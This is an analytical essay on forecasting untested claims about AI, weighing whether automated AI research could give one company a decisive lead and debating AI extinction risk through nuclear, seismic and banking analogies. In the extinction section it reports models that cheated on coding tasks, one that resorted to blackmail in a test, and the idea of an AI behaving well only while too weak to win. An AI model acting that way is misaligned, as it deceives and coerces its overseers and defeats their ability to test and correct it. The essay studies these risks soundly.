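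The American nuclear monopoly shows that a determined government can keep a technological lead for several years while rivals try hard to catch up, but may misjudge how long the lead will last. Shortly before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

The comparison fits AI poorly in some ways. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors. A spy could copy a finished AI model in hours, and a rival with enough computer chips could run it almost at once. Theft might therefore close a gap in AI much faster. Atomic bombs also did not help physicists design better bombs, so the American monopoly cannot show what happens to a lead when the technology speeds up its own development.

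Other cases suggest that rivals can catch up faster. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to stop its textile machinery and skilled workers from leaving, but Samuel Slater memorised the designs, emigrated in 1789 and built a spinning mill in Rhode Island. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made every existing battleship obsolete, including its own, and Germany had a similar ship in service three years later. Kokotajlo replies that a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy. That seems right, but a company that sells its models also lets competitors study them.

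A few famous cases are not a fair sample. A better test would be to define a technological lead beforehand and then count every case, as Kagan and Jackson did with seismic gaps. Without such a count, people can easily remember the leads that lasted and forget those that disappeared within months.

Even a lead that stays the same length could matter more after automation. A company that is always three months ahead has about 19 percent more ability than its rivals if ability doubles every year, but eight times as much if it doubles every month. This is why Cunningham and colleagues think that small differences in skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. Their argument does not require rivals to fall further behind in time, so Kokotajlo's mistake does not affect it. It does assume that rivals cannot copy new discoveries sooner than they can now.

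So far the leading models are close together. Stanford HAI (2026) reports a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's, in fourth place, had 1,481. The usual formula for such ratings implies that people would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 percent of the time.

### Would the lead be decisive?

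The nuclear monopoly is also the obvious analogy for the fourth link. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to a monopoly on nuclear weapons, since either would let the leader win before its rival caught up. It notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, and argues that his logic was sound even though acting on it would have been monstrous.

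The United States did not attack, and its nuclear monopoly did not bring it anything like world domination. When the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, only the Americans had the bomb, yet they answered with an airlift. Their restraint refutes the theory that a leader will use a decisive advantage, but not the claim that a large technological lead becomes decisive power. By Bostrom's definition, a leader has a decisive advantage if it *could* dominate the world, whether or not it tries. American restraint did not test whether an attempt would have succeeded, just as the sale of Credit Suisse did not test the plan that the authorities left unused.

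There is some evidence about whether an attack would have worked. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. In May 1949, when it had many more, a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. This is an expert judgement about a theory that was never tested, but the officers knew the war plan and had little reason to underrate their own weapons. A monopoly on a new weapon was worth much less before factories had produced enough of it, so von Neumann's advantage may not have been decisive.

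The same delay could limit an AI lead. thezvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes an economic and a military route to power. If AI can do most jobs, a country's economic strength would depend heavily on how much computation it can run. AI might also lead to new weapons, such as drone swarms or very effective cyberattacks. The nuclear case is probably least helpful for cyberattacks, because they may need little beyond the software, while drones and data centres take time to build.

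An acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the rest of the economy. A company could then be years ahead of its rivals in designing algorithms without having much more economic or military power than they do.

Who holds the lead also matters. The United States was already the world's richest country in 1945, while the leading AI projects belong to companies that governments can regulate or take over. According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company might gain control of its own government through lobbying and other means. Researchers could stage such a contest in a wargame, though the usual doubts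 would apply because the players have nothing real to lose.

### How the four links stand

| Link | Method | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the research | Short tasks; research questions with unpublished answers | Agents do most of the engineering, but experts rejected both papers; Anthropic reports no fully autonomous area | Partly tested |
| Its help sustains the acceleration | Estimates of the feedback; comparison with the earlier pace | Feedback of about 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, both uncertain; Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before | Partly tested |
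| The gains stay with the leader | Borrowed cases | The nuclear monopoly lasted four years; some other leads closed faster | Untriggered |
| The lead becomes decisive power | Borrowed cases; expert judgement | The monopoly did not bring domination, and the United States did not try to use it that way | Untriggered |

None of the four links counts as supported or refuted as a whole. Part of the first link, the claim that agents can do the engineering of a research project, comes closest to being supported. The first two links are easier to test than the last two because AI already does some research, so its effects appear on a small scale, like small earthquakes, whereas nobody has yet gained a lead from automating AI research.

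### Two ways to grade the claim wrongly

The small gaps between companies today do not show that the claim is false, because it is about what happens after one project automates research. Its supporters can expect a close race until then, as a bank analyst in 2005 could expect few defaults until house prices fell. If both sides predict a close race today, seeing one should not change how likely anyone thinks the claim is.

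Kokotajlo's original argument requires the leader to start at least four months ahead, and the small gaps between models make such a lead less likely. This evidence is limited because the rankings include only released models, so a project that had begun to hoard its discoveries might look no better than its rivals.

The opposite mistake is to treat rapid progress today as proof that the claim is right. Suppose rapid progress this year has a 95 percent chance if AI's feedback is already self-sustaining, and an 80 percent chance if progress instead depends on ever more money, staff and chips. Someone who starts with 50 percent credence in each theory should, after a year of rapid progress, raise their credence in self-sustaining feedback to only about 54 percent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that a system can enter the self-amplifying state before any acceleration is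 visible, so slow progress would not settle the question either.

METR's study is better evidence than rapid progress alone because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes, so a reader can reasonably become more confident in the second link. But the study looked at only one company. If its rivals' research has sped up as much, the gaps between them may not have grown, and critics of Bostrom's scenario already expected research to speed up throughout the industry. therandomarchivist's *2027* combines METR's result with remarks by Google executives and predicts that fully autonomous self-improvement will begin in 2027. That prediction can fail because it has a date, but its success would not settle the last two links.

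A fairer test of the third link would track how many months rivals take to match the leader's best model, released or not, as AI leads a growing share of research. If that share rose from 26 to 60 percent and the delay stayed the same or shrank, this would count against the claim even before anyone had fully automated AI research. A steadily growing delay would count in its favour. Outsiders would need internal data from several companies to run the test. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, but one company's data cannot show how far behind the others are.

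## How much credence an untested claim deserves

Until several companies share such data, anyone judging whether automated research would give one project an unbeatable lead has to decide how far to trust a theory in conditions nobody has seen. A simple rule makes the decision explicit:

credence = w × m + (1 − w) × b

The credence in a result if the trigger occurs is wm + (1 − w)b, where m is the probability the theory gives the result, w is the chance that the theory holds outside the range where people have tested it, and b is the probability one would give the result without the theory. If m is 0.8, b is 0.1 and w is 0.3, the credence is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31.

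| w | Credence if m is 0.8 and b is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |

When w is low, the probability m that the theory assigns to the claim has little effect on the credence. With w at 0.3, raising m from 0.8 to 1 adds 6 percentage points to the credence, while raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 14.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to safety reports. A report's estimate that a catastrophe has a 1 in a billion chance holds only if its argument is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones.

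The formula follows from the laws of probability, but people can still use the wrong value for b, which is the probability of the result if the theory is false. A person's hunch about how likely the result is may already include some belief in the theory, and using that hunch as b counts the theory twice.

The rule would have helped before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. A planner who was 90 percent sure of the theory that ruled out a magnitude 9 there could have set b at one every 1,200 years, the rate from a crude extrapolation. With m at zero, the rule gives one every 12,000 years. That rate is low, but writing it down would at least have forced the planner to consider what such an earthquake would do.

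Banking crises give a rough idea of how high w should be. The relation Alfaro and Drehmann estimated held in only about 35 percent of the crises they studied. That result comes from one simple model of economic growth, but it suggests that a w of 0.3 is not too pessimistic. Even physicists can go wrong outside the tested range. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

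### What should raise or lower w?

A measured law that links small cases to large ones is a good reason to raise w, provided nothing stops the law from applying at the larger size. The closest example in AI research is the relation between the length of a task and how often AI agents complete it. That relation is about the trigger, which is whether AI can do the research. It gives little reason to raise w because it doesn't show whether the leader would keep its gains.

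Testing the parts of a claim separately also helps, but only if the tests cover every part that matters. For the AI claim, the tests do not yet cover the last two links. Small doubts about many steps also add up. Ord and colleagues examined a safety argument for a particle collider that needed around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the argument's estimate of less than 2 in a billion for the yearly risk.

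A theory deserves more trust if it has worked in other unfamiliar conditions. For example, the relation between home equity and foreclosures held up fairly well when analysts extended it from a boom to a slump. The mixed record of past technological leads should lower w for the AI claim.

Forecasts fixed in advance would test the claim more fairly than examples chosen afterwards. METR's forecasts up to 2029 will test the idea of self-sustaining acceleration in this way, but similar forecasts of how quickly rivals catch up would be more useful for testing the rest of the claim.

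Agreement among experts should raise w only if they reached their views independently. Suppose two experts each have a 30 percent chance of relying on a flawed argument. If their arguments are independent, both are flawed 9 percent of the time. If both rely on the same assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being false, both are flawed at least 20 percent of the time. There is little agreement on the AI claim, since Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about whether a company could gain a decisive lead at all.

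For the AI claim, w is the chance that all three links after the trigger hold. If each has a 50 to 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, w is between 0.5³ and 0.7³, or about 0.13 to 0.34. Keeping m at 0.8 allows for a war or a government takeover that takes away the leader's advantage. A project might also get far ahead for an unrelated reason, such as its rivals going bankrupt, so b could be between 0.02 and 0.1. The credence is then about 12 to 34 percent.

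These inputs are judgements, and a reader who finds the military history more convincing could defend a higher figure. But a credence of 80 percent would require near certainty that all three links hold, and 1 percent would require near certainty that at least one fails.

A range is also more informative than an average. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. If nine of ten equally plausible models put a risk at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 30 percent, the average is about 3 percent, which is not close to any model's estimate.

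### Are such numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using numbers of this kind for the graver claim that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, which leaves only personal judgement.

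They accept that asteroids are an exception. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

For AI, this leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, while skilled forecasters gave 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

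Track records are little help in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a standard scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. They also point out that a model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. So w and b in the weighting rule always depend on judgement.

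These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure for extinction. They apply equally to nuclear escalation, on which the Carnegie participants disagreed even more widely, yet governments still have to decide what to do about it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this point in reply to a later article in which the same two critics treat nuclear war as less speculative than an AI catastrophe. It notes that two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

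AI Futures Project also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. It accuses the critics of assuming that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. One pandemic is weak evidence for heeding speculative warnings, since people easily forget the scares that came to nothing. But the objection to the critics' reasoning holds, because a government that refuses a precaution is acting as though the risk is too low to justify it, even if no one has estimated that risk.

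Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because those place a heavy burden on people who may reasonably doubt the danger. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

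Experts can disagree widely and still be worth consulting. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, describes the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. Anyone who dismissed both numbers because they were a thousand times apart would have ignored a good warning. However, the engineers knew the rocket in detail, and no one knows a future AI system that well.

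### Confidence without a rehearsal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident than most forecasters. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI much more capable than humans, the AI will kill everyone. In a summary included in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they call this a predictable outcome rather than a speculative risk.

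*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument, which is that engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their safety methods have to work the first time once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the goals an AI acquires in training are practically impossible to predict and very unlikely to match human ones.

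Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* develops the first point with the example of NASA's Mars Observer probe, which lost contact in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not reproduce 11 months in space. An AI poses a further problem because it might behave well only while it is too weak to win. Testing it then would be like lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Yudkowsky says he does not expect anyone to solve such problems by theory alone.

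Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages. They expect a period when systems can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world, during which engineers could find and fix problems. They point out that developers made language models much more controllable by releasing them and correcting their faults.

As *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, gradual progress does not remove the problem, because at some point people move from failures they can learn from to one that "kills the observer". But it does provide more cases close to the dangerous one. Seismologists, similarly, would much rather extrapolate to magnitude 9 from magnitude 8 than from magnitude 4. The variable w measures how much the close cases reveal about the dangerous one.

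Barnett and colleagues also call the theory unfalsifiable because they think it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing AIs, including models that cheated on coding tasks and one that resorted to blackmail in a test. Their critics answer that humans cheat and blackmail too, so these cases do not show that AIs have alien goals. Since both sides can explain this behaviour, a more informative test would be a prediction about the next generation of models that is published before their release and that the critics expect to fail.

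The three fields support the warning about safety methods more than the prediction of extinction. Stress tests and earthquake maps often failed in conditions their makers had not studied, and we have no reason to expect AI safety methods to do better. But the prediction of extinction is also a theory about untested conditions. The nuclear strategist Brodie first expected an all-out attack and later expected restraint, though no nuclear weapon was used in between. He reasoned carefully both times, so careful reasoning alone cannot justify near certainty.

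Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that disaster does not depend on one theory. If human-friendly goals are a tiny target, most mistakes engineers might make would cause an AI to miss it, and b should be much higher than 0.1. The space probe supports the claim that engineers can fail on a first attempt, but it provides no evidence that such a failure with AI would kill everyone. Lawfare also calls the thesis unproven, and asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

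Theory can justify confidence about an event that nobody can rehearse if something similar has already happened in nature. When critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists gave several arguments against it. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, and could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, similar black holes produced by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues found the combined arguments much stronger than any one alone, but still wanted further analysis because so much was at stake. Claims about superhuman AI can't be checked this way because there is no similar natural record.

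If the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares gives extinction a probability of 0.99, b is 0.1 and w is 0.3, a reader's credence in extinction should be about 37 percent, which is still alarming. A credence of 95 percent would require a w of about 0.96, far higher than the record of economic and seismological models supports.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no established counterpart to the Gutenberg-Richter law. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether to expect one. Christiano thinks developers will keep making AI more useful step by step, so an extremely powerful system should follow somewhat weaker ones that already have large effects. He expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

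Yudkowsky answers that small differences in design can produce enormous differences in effect. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. The first nuclear reactor produced hardly any power an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, though it was already close to doing so. If he is right, even a careful record of weak AI systems might not reveal the change that matters. Checking Christiano's forecast about the economy could show which of them is right, but perhaps only shortly before the dangerous systems arrived.

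AI systems also change much faster than faults do. California's next-day earthquake forecasts ran for eleven years, and the fault system stayed essentially the same throughout. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. Developers would replace today's agents many times during an eleven-year test. Researchers would therefore have to test whether a forecasting method still works from one generation of agents to the next, as banks do when they keep a risk model but change their holdings.

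Governments and companies, unlike earthquakes, can respond to forecasts. The Kyiv Independent's *China may have stopped Putin from using nuclear weapons, Blinken says* reports that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had reason to believe China had warned Russia against nuclear use. If China gave that warning because it feared escalation, the forecast of escalation may have helped prevent it. A company that stops developing an AI after a frightening forecast would likewise leave the forecast untested.

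Forecasts could also make the trigger more likely. If every company believes that the first to automate research will gain an unbeatable lead, each has a reason to hurry. Forecasters can estimate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth from the path it would follow if nobody intervened, but AI has no such baseline, because the same companies create the danger and try to reduce it. Forecasters who publish probabilities for AI should therefore state what they assume the companies will do.

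### Precaution at low credence

A low credence does not always justify doing nothing. If a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of the loss is greater than

C / (r × L)

This threshold falls as the potential loss grows. American building codes have long based their earthquake requirements on shaking with about a 2 percent chance of occurring in 50 years. The Federal Reserve makes banks hold capital against a severe recession without estimating how likely it is.

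Price applies this principle to AI and argues that people who dismiss a possible catastrophe should bear a heavier burden of proof than those who warn of it. He proposes a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about 1 in 10 million, taken from commercial aviation. Airlines can show that they meet this limit because they operate about 100,000 flights a day. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a risk is below the limit would take 30 million uneventful trials, so a developer could not meet the standard for a new kind of AI by testing alone.

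Taken too far, the principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that experts have to judge which warnings are credible, and that the claimed risks from AI are far from tiny. The first answer is sound, but the second relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. A better test, from Ord and colleagues, is whether the disaster has a plausible mechanism. Dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but so could not dropping it, and with no mechanism for either, there is no reason to think one more likely.

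In nuclear diplomacy, both action and inaction can be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it feared nuclear use. Blinken said in January 2025 that even if the probability of nuclear use had gone from 5 to 15 percent, "when it comes to nuclear weapons, nothing is more serious". If nuclear use would do 100 times as much harm as the weapons did Ukraine good, a 10-point rise in its probability would add expected harm equal to ten times that good.

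Blinken's reasoning holds even though 15 percent is a low credence. It is much less clear that anyone could tell 5 percent from 15, given how widely the Carnegie participants disagreed. Holding weapons back could also teach Russia that nuclear threats work and make later crises more dangerous. A government that considered only the danger of sending weapons would be too cautious about sending them and would reward threats too readily.

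Disagreement about a risk affects whether to take a precaution only when the estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction from AI and cost a thousandth as much as the loss. It would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.2 percent, so the median AI expert and the median skilled forecaster in the 2022 tournament should both support it. If it cost a hundredth as much as the loss, the threshold would be 2 percent, and only the AI expert should support it. The same applies to the claim about an unbeatable lead. Tracking how quickly rivals catch up is cheap enough to be worthwhile at any probability between 12 and 34 percent, but a government takeover of the leading company might be justified at one end of that range and a serious mistake at the other.
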